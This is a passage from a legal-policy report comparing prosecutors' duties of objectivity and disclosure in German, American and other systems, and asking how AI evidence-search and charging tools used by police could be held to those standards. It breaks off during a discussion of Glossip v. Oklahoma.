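# Prosecutors' duty of objectivity as a model for AI investigators working for the state

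## What are a duty of objectivity and an AI investigator?

A duty of objectivity is a legal duty on a state investigator or prosecutor to look for evidence of innocence as well as guilt. Such exculpatory evidence also includes anything that suggests the suspect is less culpable or that a witness against them is unreliable. Germany and many other civil-law countries write the duty into their codes of criminal procedure, and the treaty that established the International Criminal Court imposes it on the court's prosecutor. Common-law countries such as the United States rely more on a narrower rule that the state must give the defence any helpful material it already has.

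Police forces and prosecution services now use AI systems for part of this work. Software sorts the contents of seized phones, summarizes case files, drafts indictments and, in at least one Chinese experiment, chooses the charge. A detective who overlooks a message that would have cleared the accused and an algorithm that ranks it too low do much the same harm. Whether the law could hold these systems to the standard it sets for officials depends on what that standard is, and lawyers use similar words for three different obligations.

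### Three duties and 60,000 messages

Suppose a woman tells the police that a man she knows assaulted her, and he says the contact was friendly. The police copy her phone, which holds 60,000 messages. Twelve of them support his account, but no officer knows this yet. That volume is realistic. University of Warwick's *Digital forensics* describes investigations that routinely cover months or years of messages across several apps. At ten seconds per message, an officer would need about 167 hours to read them all.

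A duty of objectivity requires somebody to look for the 12. The search has to draw on the suspect's account as well as the complainant's, so it should cover how the two wrote to each other before and after that day and what she told friends, as well as any threats or mentions of injury. The duty also extends beyond the phone to the witness whom only the suspect has named. It concerns effort more than result, so an investigator who searched sensibly and found nine of the 12 has not obviously broken it. Official wording can be weaker than "look for". International guidelines for prosecutors, in the text on the Atlas of Torture website, require them to "act with objectivity" and to pay attention to all relevant circumstances, whether those help or harm the suspect. A prosecutor could pay careful attention to all the evidence she has been given without ever looking for more.

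A duty of disclosure requires the state to give the defence helpful material that it already holds. This is hard to apply in the example, because the state has a copy of all 60,000 messages on a police server, but nobody there could identify the 12 helpful ones. If the duty covers only what an official has recognised as helpful, the police could comply by not reading the messages. If it covers everything on the server, they could comply by sending the defence the phone's entire contents, which would expose the complainant's private life to the man she has accused and leave his solicitor with 167 hours of reading.

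The minister-of-justice ideal is the common-law idea that a prosecutor should seek a just outcome and not merely a conviction. Under Canada's model code for lawyers, a prosecutor is "not to seek to convict but to see that justice is done". *Reconceiving the Standard Conception of the Prosecutor*, an article in the Canadian Bar Review, points out that Canadian lawyers otherwise act as resolute advocates within the bounds of the law. In the example, the ideal matters most once the 12 messages have surfaced. The messages do not settle the case, because people sometimes write warmly to someone who has assaulted them, and a friendly exchange one week proves little about an evening the next. The prosecutor has to ask honestly whether the case still deserves a trial and, if it does, give the messages due weight.

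An official can keep any one of these duties and break another. A detective who finds the 12 messages and logs them properly but never sends them on has searched objectively and failed to disclose. If her colleague searches only for threats, reads 300 messages and gives the defence all of them, he has disclosed everything the police have seen, but he has missed the 12 because he didn't search objectively. A prosecutor may have both the search and the disclosure in order and still press a charge she no longer believes in, because she expects the man to plead guilty rather than risk a long sentence. The outcome may also be just even though the search was neglected. A prosecutor who drops the case because of a weak medical report, when nobody has opened the phone, may have reached the just outcome by luck.

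In software, these failures need different remedies. Better search would have helped the colleague who looked only for threats, but it would not have stopped the detective from keeping the messages to herself.

### Who corrects a one-sided investigation

The harm done by a one-sided investigation depends on who else can look for evidence. *The role of prosecutors*, a teaching text from the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC), divides legal systems into two broad traditions. In adversarial procedure, used in common-law countries, prosecution and defence compete and the judge acts as a referee, on the theory that the contest will bring out the truth. In inquisitorial procedure, used in civil-law countries, officials do more of the work of establishing what happened. According to UNODC, the prosecutor's role before trial also varies. Prosecutors in some countries have overall responsibility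 for the investigation, while in others they play a smaller part and mainly oversee the police.

In an adversarial system, the defence is the main check. It can make its own inquiries, but it rarely has the money or legal powers to repeat the police's work, and it sees only the state material that the prosecution discloses. In England and Wales, the 12 messages would probably count as unused material, which is relevant material from the investigation that the prosecution does not rely on at trial. If no one discloses them, the judge has no ordinary way of learning that they exist.

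In an inquisitorial system the corrective is the case file, the full written record of the investigation, which goes to the court and is open to the defence. A judge who finds a gap in it can usually order more evidence. The file is a real safeguard against hiding evidence but a weaker one against failing to look for it, because it doesn't record a line of inquiry that nobody followed, and a judge who reads a tidy record of the complainant's evidence may see no gap. AI makes this problem worse, because when software ranks 60,000 messages and an officer reads the top 500, the file may contain those 500 and nothing about the ranking.

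### What counts as an AI investigator

In this report, an AI investigator is an AI system that searches, selects, summarises or pursues evidence for a police force or prosecution service, with any degree of human direction. The term covers a wide range of products, which differ mainly in how much of a human investigator's judgement they take over.

Searching and ranking evidence takes over the least of an investigator's work. Axios' *AI is reshaping police detective work, starting with cold cases* (2026) reports that American police departments use AI to sift very large collections of evidence in cold cases, missing-person investigations and trial preparation. The Indiana Lawyer's *Detectives test out a potential crime-fighting partner* describes one such tool, Longeye, in Oklahoma City. It translated ten calls by a suspect in a child rape case, and an investigator found a confession among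 them. It also cut the time one user spent monitoring murder suspects' jail calls from about 20 hours a week to under five. That user praised the system for understanding that its "sole job was to be a fact finder". That may be true, but detectives chose which facts to look for, and they hope to find confessions.

Systems that summarise and draft go further, because an official may read the summary instead of the evidence. In August 2026 prosecutors in Shihezi, a city in Xinjiang, loaded seven volumes of a case, more than 800 pages, into a system their own office had built. A little over ten minutes later they had a draft review report of more than 20,000 characters, according to the Chinese newspaper 法治日报 (Legal Daily), in *“云石智检”跑出办案“加速度”* (2026). The software flags contradictions and doubtful facts, some of which will help the suspect. It also quotes interrogation records word for word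 with page references, so a prosecutor can quickly check what the draft says. She still has to read the whole file to find out what the draft omits.

Some products help to choose the next line of inquiry. Cellebrite, which sells phone-extraction tools to police, markets an "agentic" system called Genesis, which carries out a chain of steps by itself. It builds timelines from a phone's contents and generates leads. In Cellebrite's *Agentic AI for Digital Investigations*, an Australian counter-terrorism detective credits it with leads that he would have expected from dozens of experienced analysts. His testimonial appears in the vendor's own publication and gives no count of leads that pointed away from a suspect. Zhou (2026), in *用数智技术赋能检察监督、守护民生*, reports that prosecutors in Hangzhou use AI agents in intellectual-property cases to screen electronic data for accomplices whom the police missed.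 A duty of objectivity bears most directly on such systems because it governs where to look, and an instruction to find missed accomplices directs the search only toward guilt.

Systems at the far end of the scale recommend a charge. The best-known example comes from the Pudong district of Shanghai, where researchers and the local prosecution office built what the press called an AI prosecutor. The Korea Times' *'More than 97% accuracy': Chinese scientists develop AI 'prosecutor'* (2021) reports that the system was trained on more than 17,000 cases from 2015 to 2020 and covered eight common offences, including intentional injury, with 97 percent accuracy. A person wrote a description of the case, and the software extracted 1,000 traits from it. If the police had never found the 12 messages, the description would not have mentioned them, and the software could have accused the wrong man even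 if the charge matched the description perfectly.

How closely people supervise a system is separate from what the system does. An officer may carefully check every result of a charging system, or accept a simple keyword ranking without checking it.

### Where states stood in 2025 and 2026

Most of the 31 European states that answered a questionnaire from the Consultative Council of European Prosecutors (CCPE), an advisory body of the Council of Europe, reported that their prosecutors made no general use of AI or were at an early stage of using it (CCPE 2025). The CCPE published the answers in October 2025, and the United Kingdom was not among the 31. Prosecutors who did use AI mostly wanted help with legal research, transcription, translation or anonymising decisions.

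A few countries went further. Austrian prosecutors, working with the police, use AI to analyse large data sets and organise the facts of very large cases. Danish prosecutors may use generally available AI tools to analyse evidence, develop strategy and predict outcomes, but not to make prosecutorial decisions. France was experimenting with using AI to predict outcomes in routine road-traffic cases, and was testing on closed files whether it could draft requests for searches and wiretaps.

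In Germany, AI can play a part in a case even if no prosecutor uses it. German prosecutors reported no AI use of their own, and the constitution reserves their decisions to humans. But the police may analyse large amounts of data with AI, and prosecutors can receive the results in the police material. The case file must then record that investigators used AI. Latvian prosecutors have to tell the court and the defence when they use AI. Prosecutors in Luxembourg, who use Microsoft's Copilot for document analysis and other tasks, do not have to. The CCPE found that respondents worried little about bias, mainly because they used AI for tasks where they thought bias was not a concern, but this reasoning fits transcription better than Austria's data analysis.

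British plans concern the kind of material in the running example. A government announcement, *PoliceAI to speed up investigations and fight crime*, promises large pilots in up to ten forces over 2026–27 to help officers "triage, disclose and summarise digital evidence". The College of Policing's *Review and process evaluation of AI digital investigation tools* describes a study of what such tools can do, what they cost and how they affect productivity and the outcome of investigations. In the United States, The Indiana Lawyer counted 35 law enforcement agencies in the early stages of adopting Longeye.

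China has gone furthest, with the 206 System, which the Shanghai High People's Court developed with the company iFlyTek. According to the University of Oxford's *China*, an overview of AI in Chinese criminal justice, the system began largely as a check that each required piece of evidence was present, and it had reached its fourth version by 2025. A checklist can reveal that a medical report is missing, which may well help a suspect, but no checklist would include 12 messages that nobody knows about. A Shanghai police officer therefore went too far in 2019 in saying that the software made it impossible to fabricate or omit evidence. Defence lawyers are badly placed to find what the checklist misses. *When Algorithms Meet Justice* (Wu and Lin, 2026), a study that draws on data from Shanghai's prosecution service, found that they have no access to the system and often do not know that prosecutors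 are using it.

The Pudong charging machine is harder to trace after 2021. Since then, the use of AI for drafting and checking has spread. In November 2026, 法治日报 reported in *由“数字检察”向“数智检察”迈进* (2026) that more than 700 prosecution offices had used an assistance system for common offences such as theft, fraud and dangerous driving in over 70,000 cases. The newspaper lists eight functions, including case review, sentencing help, document drafting and assistance in court, and adds that the system automatically detects contradictions in the evidence. The list does not include charging as a separate function, but the system writes first drafts of indictments, which contain charges. Rules are starting to follow. Jiang, Cai and Hu (2026) report in *湖北：全面规范人工智能辅助刑事办案* that prosecutors in Hubei province issued operating guidelines for AI in criminal cases in 2026.

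### Why compare AI investigators with prosecutors

Most other professions would be poor models for these systems. Defence lawyers and private detectives owe loyalty to one side. A judge owes fairness to both sides but, at least in the adversarial tradition, does not gather the evidence. The state pays a prosecutor, the police bring her their cases and colleagues may judge her by her convictions, yet she also has obligations to the person she is investigating. Tasmania's public prosecutor's office, DPP Tasmania, says that prosecutors have obligations of varying degree to the court, the community, the accused, victims, witnesses and defence counsel, and warns that some of these interests will conflict.

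An AI investigator would be in much the same position. A police force buys it, officers write its instructions, and the suspect whose liberty depends on its search has no say in either. Prosecutors have worked under that tension for generations, in countries with quite different rules. From their long record of statutes, scandals and reforms, one can learn which arrangements made officials look for evidence like the 12 messages and which only told them to. The comparison has limits, since software can't lose its career over a hidden document as a prosecutor can. Software can, however, be tested repeatedly on the same case. An auditor can run it over the same phone a hundred times and count how often it finds all 12 messages, but a prosecutor can't forget a case and investigate it again from the start.

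## Do German prosecutors look for evidence of innocence?

German law has required prosecutors to look for evidence of innocence since 1879, when the country's first national Code of Criminal Procedure took effect. Researchers know much less about how well prosecutors comply. For decades, legal scholars cited the requirement as if it described what prosecutors did, and hardly anyone visited their offices to check.

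### The duty from first complaint to appeal

Suppose a German prosecutor receives the assault complaint and the phone with 60,000 messages. Section 160 of the Code requires her to investigate once she learns of a suspected offence. Section 160(2) imposes the duty of objectivity and also requires her to secure any evidence that might otherwise disappear. Securing evidence early matters to the suspect because German investigations can start in secret. A bar might overwrite its camera footage after a week, before he knows that anyone is investigating him, and he can't recover it later.

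Under section 163a, the authorities have to question the suspect before they end the investigation and charge him. He can ask them to take evidence in his favour, such as the messages from the weeks around the alleged assault or the testimony of a friend. The prosecutor has to agree only if she thinks the evidence matters, which is a weakness because a prosecutor who has already made up her mind will find less of it important. The suspect may also make his own inquiries, but no witness has to talk to him. To get the police to search a flat, his lawyer has to persuade the prosecutor, who then has to persuade a judge.

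Section 147 lets defence counsel inspect the case file and the evidence in official custody, which would normally include the copy of the phone. The prosecutor can hold back sensitive parts while she is still investigating, but not afterwards. So the defence can look for helpful messages without depending on an official to spot them, but it has to do the searching itself.

After the investigation, section 170 allows the prosecutor to bring a charge only if she has found sufficient grounds, which German lawyers understand to mean that a conviction is likely. Otherwise she must close the case. She can't sensibly estimate the chance of a conviction without knowing what the defence could show, so if she takes section 170 seriously, she has a practical reason to obey section 160(2) as well. If she does charge, judges review the file and decide whether the case deserves a trial, and they may take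 further evidence first.

At trial, the court becomes responsible for finding the facts. Section 244(2) requires the judges to seek out all evidence relevant to the decision on their own initiative. The presiding judge summons the witnesses and questions them first. The defence can file motions for more evidence, and the court may refuse them only on limited grounds. Section 296(2) allows the prosecutor to appeal in the defendant's favour. If a local court convicts the man and the prosecutor finds the 12 messages the next morning, she can ask for a new trial herself.

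### The most objective authority in the world

German lawyers often call their prosecution service the most objective authority in the world. Trentmann (2016), in *Der politische Staatsanwalt*, traces the phrase to a morals trial in Berlin in 1900, where a senior prosecutor named Isenbiel told the court that the prosecution was the most objective authority until it filed charges, and that it weighed the pros and cons with great care. His claim was more modest than the current phrase, because it covered only the time before the charge and didn't include the words "in the world".

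A year later, the criminal law scholar Franz von Liszt sarcastically added the words "in the world". German prosecutors had a legal duty to pursue every offence for which they had enough evidence. Liszt wrote that this duty might lead "a mere civil lawyer" to mistake the prosecution for the most objective authority in the world, when it was a party to the case. He thought anyone who read the statute on the courts would see the error, because it required prosecutors to obey their superiors, and the chain of command ended with the minister of justice.

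The legislators of 1877 had worried about the same thing. Critics distrusted an office that took orders from the government and had a near-monopoly on bringing charges. According to Trentmann, the Code's duties to prosecute and to investigate both sides were meant to calm that distrust. So the duty of objectivity began partly as a counterweight to political control. Most people who repeat Liszt's phrase today mean it as praise, and Trentmann thinks the praise is broadly justified.

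### Orders from the minister

Liszt's objection still has some force, because the rule he pointed to has hardly changed. Under the Courts Constitution Act, prosecutors must follow their superiors' instructions, even in individual cases. State justice ministers supervise the prosecutors in their states, and the federal minister supervises the Federal Prosecutor General, who handles terrorism, treason and similar cases. But other law limits this power. The Federal Constitutional Court has held that instructions may serve only purposes proper to criminal justice, and lawyers now agree that a minister can't release a prosecutor from the duty to prosecute. An order to ignore an alibi would be just as unlawful. Politicians usually say that ministers don't use the power anyway.

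A 2015 case made that harder to believe. The blog netzpolitik.org had published extracts from internal documents of the domestic intelligence agency, and the agency's president filed criminal complaints. The Federal Prosecutor General, Harald Range, opened a treason investigation and commissioned an outside expert to assess whether the documents contained state secrets. The expert indicated that at least one of them did. Range then said publicly that the justice ministry had ordered him to stop the expert's report. The minister, Heiko Maas, denied giving an order and said the two sides had agreed on the step. Maas had Range sent into early retirement, and the investigation ended soon after.

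The alleged order would have helped the suspects, two journalists whom few people wanted to see in prison. It would still have gone against the idea behind section 160(2), because a politician would have stopped an inquiry when the answer was about to become inconvenient. A minister with that power could also use it to harm unpopular suspects. Trentmann concludes more cautiously that even if Maas gave no formal order, the wording of the Act makes interference look possible, and that this appearance damages public trust.

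On 27 May 2019 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that German prosecutors could not issue European arrest warrants, because a minister might instruct them in an individual case. The court did not need to find that any minister had done so. German judges have had to issue these warrants since then, but the ruling did not change ministers' power to instruct prosecutors in domestic cases.

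Reform has been slow. Later in 2019 the Free Democrats and the Greens, both then in opposition, each asked the Bundestag to end ministers' power to give instructions in individual cases. Opponents replied that the prosecution service belongs to the executive and does not differ enough from other authorities to need special treatment. Neither proposal became law. In 2024 the justice ministry drafted a milder bill that would have required ministers to put such instructions in writing and give reasons, but the governing coalition collapsed that November before the bill passed.

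A respectable argument for ministerial control is that it lets parliament hold a minister to account for how prosecutors use their power. Few people in Germany have made this argument loudly. *Prosecutorial Accountability in the Rechtsstaat*, a comparison of German and American prosecutors, reports that the most visible calls for reform in Germany have come from judges and prosecutors, who want more political independence and have not asked for more accountability. Independence would protect an honest search from a minister's interference, but it wouldn't make a prosecutor search the phone for anything other than threats.

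Norway has a similar duty with less political control over prosecutors. Under its Criminal Procedure Act, investigators must clarify what speaks for a suspect as well as what speaks against him. Norwegian prosecutors formally answer to the King in Council, in effect the government, but Kjelby (2015), in *Some Aspects of and Perspectives on the Public Prosecutor's Objectivity*, reports that they have full autonomy in individual cases. Kjelby, a former prosecutor, regards objectivity as first of all a matter of professionalism and personal attitude, but he doesn't want courts to rely on it. Under the case law of the European Court of Human Rights, a trial isn't fair if the police or prosecutors alone decide which facts are relevant, however objective they may be, so some form of judicial control is necessary. Kjelby cites a Finnish case from 2009 in which the law had obliged the prosecutor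 to delete some data from covert phone surveillance, so nobody could check afterwards whether it would have helped the defence.

### Inside sixteen prosecution offices

Ministers take an interest in very few cases. In the others, a prosecutor's habits and workload probably matter more, and the best evidence on these comes from *The German Prosecution Service* (Boyne, 2014). Shawn Boyne, an American who practised law for nine years before taking up political science, did field research in 16 German prosecution offices between 2004 and 2010. She interviewed prosecutors, judges, defence lawyers and police officers, and observed them at work. Prosecutors also invited her to their morning coffee meetings, where colleagues passed on the office's unwritten rules. In return, she promised anonymity and gave the places invented names.

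She went partly because so few German scholars had. They tended to cite the Code as conclusive evidence of what prosecutors did, assuming that prosecutors investigated facts for and against the suspect because the law required it. American scholars had admired the German system on much the same basis, even though they were used to finding gaps between law and practice at home.

Boyne concluded that organisational incentives and norms determine how German prosecutors investigate and prosecute more than legal limits do. The Code assumes a thorough and expensive search for the truth. From the late 1970s, however, caseloads rose faster than resources, and legislators gave prosecutors increasing freedom to drop minor cases. By the time of her research, prosecutors were dismissing or deferring most of their cases, and many cases no longer got a full investigation. One appellate judge accused prosecutors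 of an "in and out box" mentality, in which they put closing the file ahead of finding out what had happened. Boyne notes that appellate judges don't face the same daily pressure.

Serious cases could also end early through confession agreements, in which the defendant confesses in return for a milder sentence. Courts began to accept these agreements long before the legislature approved them in 2009. The court still has a duty to find the truth, but in practice it may accept an account that comes largely from the defendant. An innocent man who expects to lose at trial has a reason to make such an agreement, and once he confesses, nobody has much reason to keep checking evidence that might clear him, such as the complainant's messages.

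Boyne found that German prosecutors want to close cases quickly. They have jobs for life and don't stand for election, and she found no general drive to win convictions of the kind American prosecutors are said to have. The wish to close cases can help innocent people, because dropping a minor accusation is a quick way to deal with it. The danger is greater when a case looks strong at first glance, since a prosecutor in a hurry has no reason to question it. Some German defence lawyers have taken a harsher view. In 1974 Hans Dahs summed up prosecutors' practice as *in dubio pro Anklage*, "when in doubt, charge", a play on the rule that doubt should favour the accused.

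The interviews and coffee meetings in Boyne's study show what prosecutors consider normal, but not how often they missed evidence of innocence, and she didn't reinvestigate closed cases to find out. Her fieldwork is also more than 15 years old, and some of the offices she saw still directed investigations with handwritten notes. Electronic files have changed the paperwork since then, but I doubt they have removed the pressure to close cases, because phones now hold much more material.

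### The police do most of the searching

A prosecutor can weigh only the evidence that reaches her, and most of it comes from the police. In *The Competence of the Police in Investigation Proceedings*, a lecture from the early 2000s, Siegismund said the police take the first steps in about 80 percent of cases. He was a senior official in the federal justice ministry and had no obvious reason to disparage the system. Formally, the prosecutor leads every investigation. Under national guidelines, she should examine the suspect and the main witnesses herself in important or difficult cases, and at least set the direction of the others. According to Siegismund, prosecutors do lead in homicide, political and complex economic cases, but elsewhere this power goes "largely unexercised". The police usually investigate alone until the case is ready for a decision.

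Siegismund illustrated the risk with a story about a house guest. A shop assistant had given her a Czech 100-crown note as change instead of a 100-mark note, which was worth far more. He took her to the police station, where officers heard her complaint, confronted the assistant, failed to clear the matter up and kept the note. When he asked about the case a few days later, he learned that they had written no report. In his story the lack of a report protected a possible offender, but a suspect's alibi can be lost in the same way if an officer hears it and doesn't write it down.

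In the assault case, a police officer would probably choose the search terms for the phone, and the prosecutor would read the officer's report. Lawyers generally think the duty of objectivity binds the police too, but the prosecutor can enforce it only if she asks how they searched. If the police had used AI to rank the messages, she would also need to ask what they had told it to look for. Siegismund warned that a trial usually can't repair mistakes from the investigation. His figures are old, and one gap he listed has since been closed, because defence lawyers now have the right to attend police interviews with suspects.

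### Can the court catch what the prosecutor missed?

Defenders of the German system can accept much of this and still argue that it protects innocent people well. Their best argument is that this protection doesn't depend on the prosecutor's virtue. She must open her file to the defence, and judges with their own duty to find the truth then examine it. She has little to gain from a charge they will reject. Bohlander (2011), in *Basic Concepts of German Criminal Procedure*, adds that German judges must explain in writing why the evidence convinced them, which an English jury never does. A higher court can review those reasons, and with minor exceptions a convicted defendant can appeal without permission.

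The file still leaves out any evidence that nobody looked for, and not every appeal can correct that. A defendant convicted by a local court can get a completely new trial, but serious cases start in a higher court, and from there he can appeal only on points of law. He may argue that the judges neglected their duty under section 244(2), but he then has to name the evidence they should have sought, which he can't do if he doesn't know about the 12 messages.

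German courts sometimes convict innocent people. *Comparing Injustices* calls this the "elephant in the room", though it credits German law with protecting the truth throughout the criminal process. Manfred Genditzki, a caretaker in Bavaria, spent more than 13 years in prison. Two panels of judges, both with a duty to seek out the truth, convicted him of drowning an elderly woman in her bath, first in 2010 and again in 2012. His defence later produced a computer simulation of how she could have fallen and a new calculation of when she died. In 2023 a Munich court acquitted him after a retrial. One case can't show how often such errors happen, but in this one the decisive evidence came from the defence, years after the prosecutors and judges had finished their work.

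At the end of that retrial, the prosecution asked for an acquittal. German prosecutors are free to do so whenever the evidence at trial falls short, and their supporters often cite such requests as a sign of objectivity. Good figures on how often this happens are hard to find and would be hard to interpret, since frequent requests could mean either that prosecutors keep an open mind in court or that they charge too many people.

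### What happens to a prosecutor who doesn't look

Two offences in the Criminal Code cover the worst breaches. Section 339 sets one to five years in prison for judges and other officials who pervert justice for or against a party. Section 344 sets up to ten years for officials who intentionally or knowingly prosecute an innocent person. Both offences require intent. The prosecutor could go to prison if she found the 12 messages, understood that they cleared the man and charged him anyway, but neither offence would apply if she never opened the phone because she had 40 other files to close that week. Yet Boyne's research suggests that the second kind of failure is much more likely. Software would also fail in this second way, since a program has no intent.

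The suspect can't easily get a one-sided prosecutor off the case either. The *German Code of Criminal Procedure* bars a judge who has already worked on the case as a prosecutor or police officer, and it allows a challenge to any judge whose impartiality is in reasonable doubt. The same rules cover lay judges and the clerk who keeps the record, but not prosecutors. A suspect can complain to the prosecutor's superior, but scholars disagree about whether he has a right to a replacement and whether he can go to court if the superior refuses.

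Nowak (2024), in *Die institutionelle Stellung des Staatsanwalts im Strafverfahren*, notes that lawyers have argued about this gap for decades without a satisfactory solution. He wants the legislature to write rules on biased prosecutors, but doubts that they would be enough. He argues, based on psychological research into how people cling to their first decisions, that nobody can both pursue a suspect and remain as neutral as the Code demands. He would therefore give the defence much stronger rights during the investigation, including a larger part in questioning witnesses. At trial he would let the prosecutor argue one side openly, while the judge could still step in and look for the truth.

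## What does the minister-of-justice ideal require of common-law prosecutors?

American law has no general equivalent of section 160(2) of the German Code. It requires prosecutors to seek justice and to disclose evidence that helps the defence, but mostly leaves the defence to search for that evidence. *The Prosecution Bar* (Ortman, 2023) traces the call to seek justice to an 1854 essay by George Sharswood, a Philadelphia judge, who wrote that the attorney general "stands as impartial as a judge". The American Bar Association (ABA), the main national body for lawyers, put a similar idea into its ethics canons in 1908, but a constitutional rule on disclosure came only in 1963.

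### Hard blows and foul ones

The best-known statement of the minister-of-justice ideal comes from *Berger v. United States* (1935), in which the U.S. Supreme Court overturned a man's conviction for conspiring to pass counterfeit banknotes because of the prosecutor's misconduct at trial. According to VanHofwegen's case summary, *Berger v. United States*, the federal prosecutor misstated facts, bullied witnesses and implied that he personally knew they were lying. The Court wrote that the government's interest in a prosecution is "not that it shall win a case, but that justice shall be done", and that a prosecutor may strike hard blows but not foul ones. All of this misconduct took place in open court, and the Court wrote little about how a prosecutor should investigate.

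The Court also justified its strictness by noting that jurors expect a prosecutor to be fair and so give his insinuations too much weight. The same trust was at issue in a Canadian case, *Boucher v The Queen*, reported in 1955. Counsel for the Crown had told a murder jury in Quebec that the Crown investigates serious cases fully and says so if it concludes that the accused is innocent. Jurors could easily take this to mean that an impartial official had already found the man guilty. The Supreme Court of Canada ordered a new trial, and Justice Ivan Rand wrote that the prosecutor's role "excludes any notion of winning or losing". The Crown's reputation for objectivity had helped to convict the man, and a police force that described its software as neutral would invite jurors to make the same mistake.

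The ABA turned part of the ideal into a rule of conduct in Rule 3.8 of its Model Rules, which bind lawyers once their state adopts them. Paragraph (d), quoted in Hoeffel's *Prosecutorial Discretion at the Core* (2005), requires prosecutors to give the defence, in good time, all evidence they know of that tends to negate guilt or mitigate the offence. Beyond a few such rules, Medwed's *The Prosecutor as Minister of Justice* (2009) finds the ideal vague, with few concrete principles to guide prosecutors, especially after a conviction. Without such guidance, office culture can lead prosecutors to focus on winning convictions. At a job interview, a prosecutor's office asked one of Medwed's students whether his legal experience had let him "taste blood". Prosecutors in Chicago once competed to be the first to convict defendants with a combined weight of 4,000 pounds.

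### What the prosecution must hand over

The constitutional duty of disclosure began with *Brady v. Maryland* in 1963. John Brady admitted taking part in a robbery but said his companion had killed the victim. His lawyer asked for the companion's statements, and the prosecutor held back the one in which the companion admitted the killing. A jury sentenced Brady to death. The Supreme Court held that a prosecutor violates due process by withholding favourable evidence that the defence has asked for if it is material to guilt or punishment, even if the prosecutor acted in good faith. Brady won a new hearing only on his sentence, because the statement made him less culpable but did not clear him of murder.

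In *Giglio v. United States* (1972) the Court applied the rule to impeachment evidence, which undermines a witness's credibility. A prosecutor had promised not to charge the government's key witness, a bank teller, if he testified. A different prosecutor tried the case, apparently without knowing about the promise. The Court held that a promise by one government lawyer counted as a promise by the government. In the assault case, a message in which the complainant gave a friend a different account of the evening would be impeachment evidence.

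*United States v. Bagley* (1985) defined evidence as material if there is a "reasonable probability" that the result would have been different had the defence received it. Gershman points out in *Bad Faith Exception to Prosecutorial Immunity for Brady Violations* that the defendant has to prove this probability. For most other constitutional errors, the prosecution has to prove that the error did no harm.

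Ten years later, in *Kyles v. Whitley*, the Court dealt with evidence that the police do not pass on to prosecutors. New Orleans police had conflicting statements from an informant who might have committed the murder himself, but the defence did not get them. The Court held that a prosecutor has a duty to learn of favourable evidence known to the police and others working on the case, and that judges must weigh all the withheld items together. So if the 12 messages were material, the detective who found them and kept them to herself would put the prosecution in breach. It is less clear whether a message that only software had flagged would count as known to anyone.

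### Predicting a verdict before the trial

An appeal judge applying the *Bagley* test has a transcript of what the witnesses said and what the defence argued, so she can ask how much one more document would have added. The prosecutor has to answer the same question before the trial. She must imagine the trial with and without the document and compare the likely verdicts. She must also do this alone, because the defence can't argue for the importance of a document it doesn't know about. The National Registry of Exonerations, a university project that collects exoneration cases, raises this difficulty in a report quoted in Criminal Legal News' *New Report Shows More Than Half of Wrongful Convictions Involved Misconduct*: "how can anyone know whether a jury would have decided a case differently"?

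The test gives the least help to the defendants who most need it. The stronger the rest of the case, the less likely one document is to change the outcome, so a prosecutor who overrates her case will sincerely conclude that she has nothing to disclose. Gershman, a former Manhattan prosecutor, notes that a prosecutor preparing for trial almost certainly believes the defendant is guilty and may see contradictory evidence as irrelevant or unreliable.

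Hoeffel describes a case in which a prosecutor withheld evidence that undermined his main witness. In 1995 a teenager shot Michael Gerardi in the face outside a New Orleans restaurant. Three weeks later Connie Babin, who had been with Gerardi, picked 16-year-old Shareef Cousin from a set of photographs, and she became the main witness at his trial. Cousin had a video of himself playing basketball that night, and his coach testified that he had driven him home, but the jury convicted Cousin and sentenced him to death. The prosecutor, Roger Jordan, had not told the defence that Babin first said she had not seen the gunman's face well, or that she wasn't wearing her glasses or contact lenses and could see only patterns and shapes. He later explained that he had withheld a statement because parts of it pointed to Cousin's guilt, so he considered it unhelpful to the defence. The evidence eventually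 came out and the case collapsed. A disciplinary board cleared Jordan in 2004, but Louisiana's supreme court disagreed the following year and gave him a deferred three-month suspension.

The U.S. Supreme Court has said that a prudent prosecutor will resolve doubts in favour of disclosure. Hoeffel, who spent eight years as a defence lawyer, thinks this is wishful because the same Court gives prosecutors so much room to withhold evidence. She quotes a judge who used to be a prosecutor and whose test is simpler: prosecutors should hand over any evidence that makes them think "Ouch, that hurts". Rule 3.8(d) comes close to this test because it has no materiality requirement. But it covers only evidence that the prosecutor knows about, so unlike *Kyles*, it doesn't reach a statement that a detective never mentioned to the prosecutor.

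The choice of test would matter a great deal for software. A single friendly text rarely decides a trial, so a program that flagged only messages likely to change the verdict might flag none of the 12. An instruction to flag anything that hurts the prosecution's case would be easier to follow and check, but would produce more false alarms.

### No general duty to search

*Brady* creates no general duty to search for exculpatory evidence. A prosecutor must go through the government's own files and, after *Kyles*, find out what the police know, but she doesn't have to send anyone to interview a friend the suspect has named. Lawyers can argue about whether those files include the unread contents of a copied phone, but *Brady* doesn't require the police to copy the phone.

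In *Arizona v. Youngblood* (1988), police had failed to refrigerate a child victim's clothing, so experts could not properly test the semen on it. The Supreme Court held that losing potentially useful evidence does not violate due process unless the police acted in bad faith, and added that police have no constitutional duty to perform any particular tests. Larry Youngblood went to prison, and in 2000 a better DNA test on the remaining evidence showed that he was innocent.

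Professional standards go slightly further. The ABA's standards for prosecutors, which are advisory, have said that a prosecutor should not intentionally avoid evidence because it might help the accused. A prosecutor who told the police to leave the phone alone for that reason would breach this standard, but one who never thought of checking it would not. In 2008 the ABA also amended Rule 3.8 to require prosecutors to investigate when they learn of new, credible and material evidence that a convicted person is probably innocent. A German prosecutor should have looked for evidence of innocence before bringing the charge. Medwed wants prosecutors' offices to set up units that look for wrongful convictions themselves, and more than 60 local prosecutors had done so by 2020.

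### When the prosecution's own witness lies

American law is stricter about false testimony than about missing evidence. Under *Napue v. Illinois* (1959), a prosecutor must correct testimony she knows is false, even if the defence could have exposed it. In *Glossip v. Oklahoma* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court ordered a new trial because prosecutors had breached this duty, more than 20 years after the conviction.

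In 1997 Justin Sneed beat the motel owner Barry Van Treese to death. Sneed said that the manager, Richard Glossip, had asked him to do it, and his word was the only direct evidence. Prosecutors had offered Glossip a deal to avoid the death penalty if he testified against Sneed. When Glossip refused, they offered Sneed the same deal to testify against Glossip, and Sneed accepted. At Glossip's second trial, in 2004, Sneed testified that he had never seen a psychiatrist, but a jail psychiatrist named Trombka had prescribed him lithium for bipolar disorder. The prosecutor's notes from a pretrial conversation with Sneed contained the words "lithium" and "Dr. Trumpet". The jury sentenced Glossip to death.

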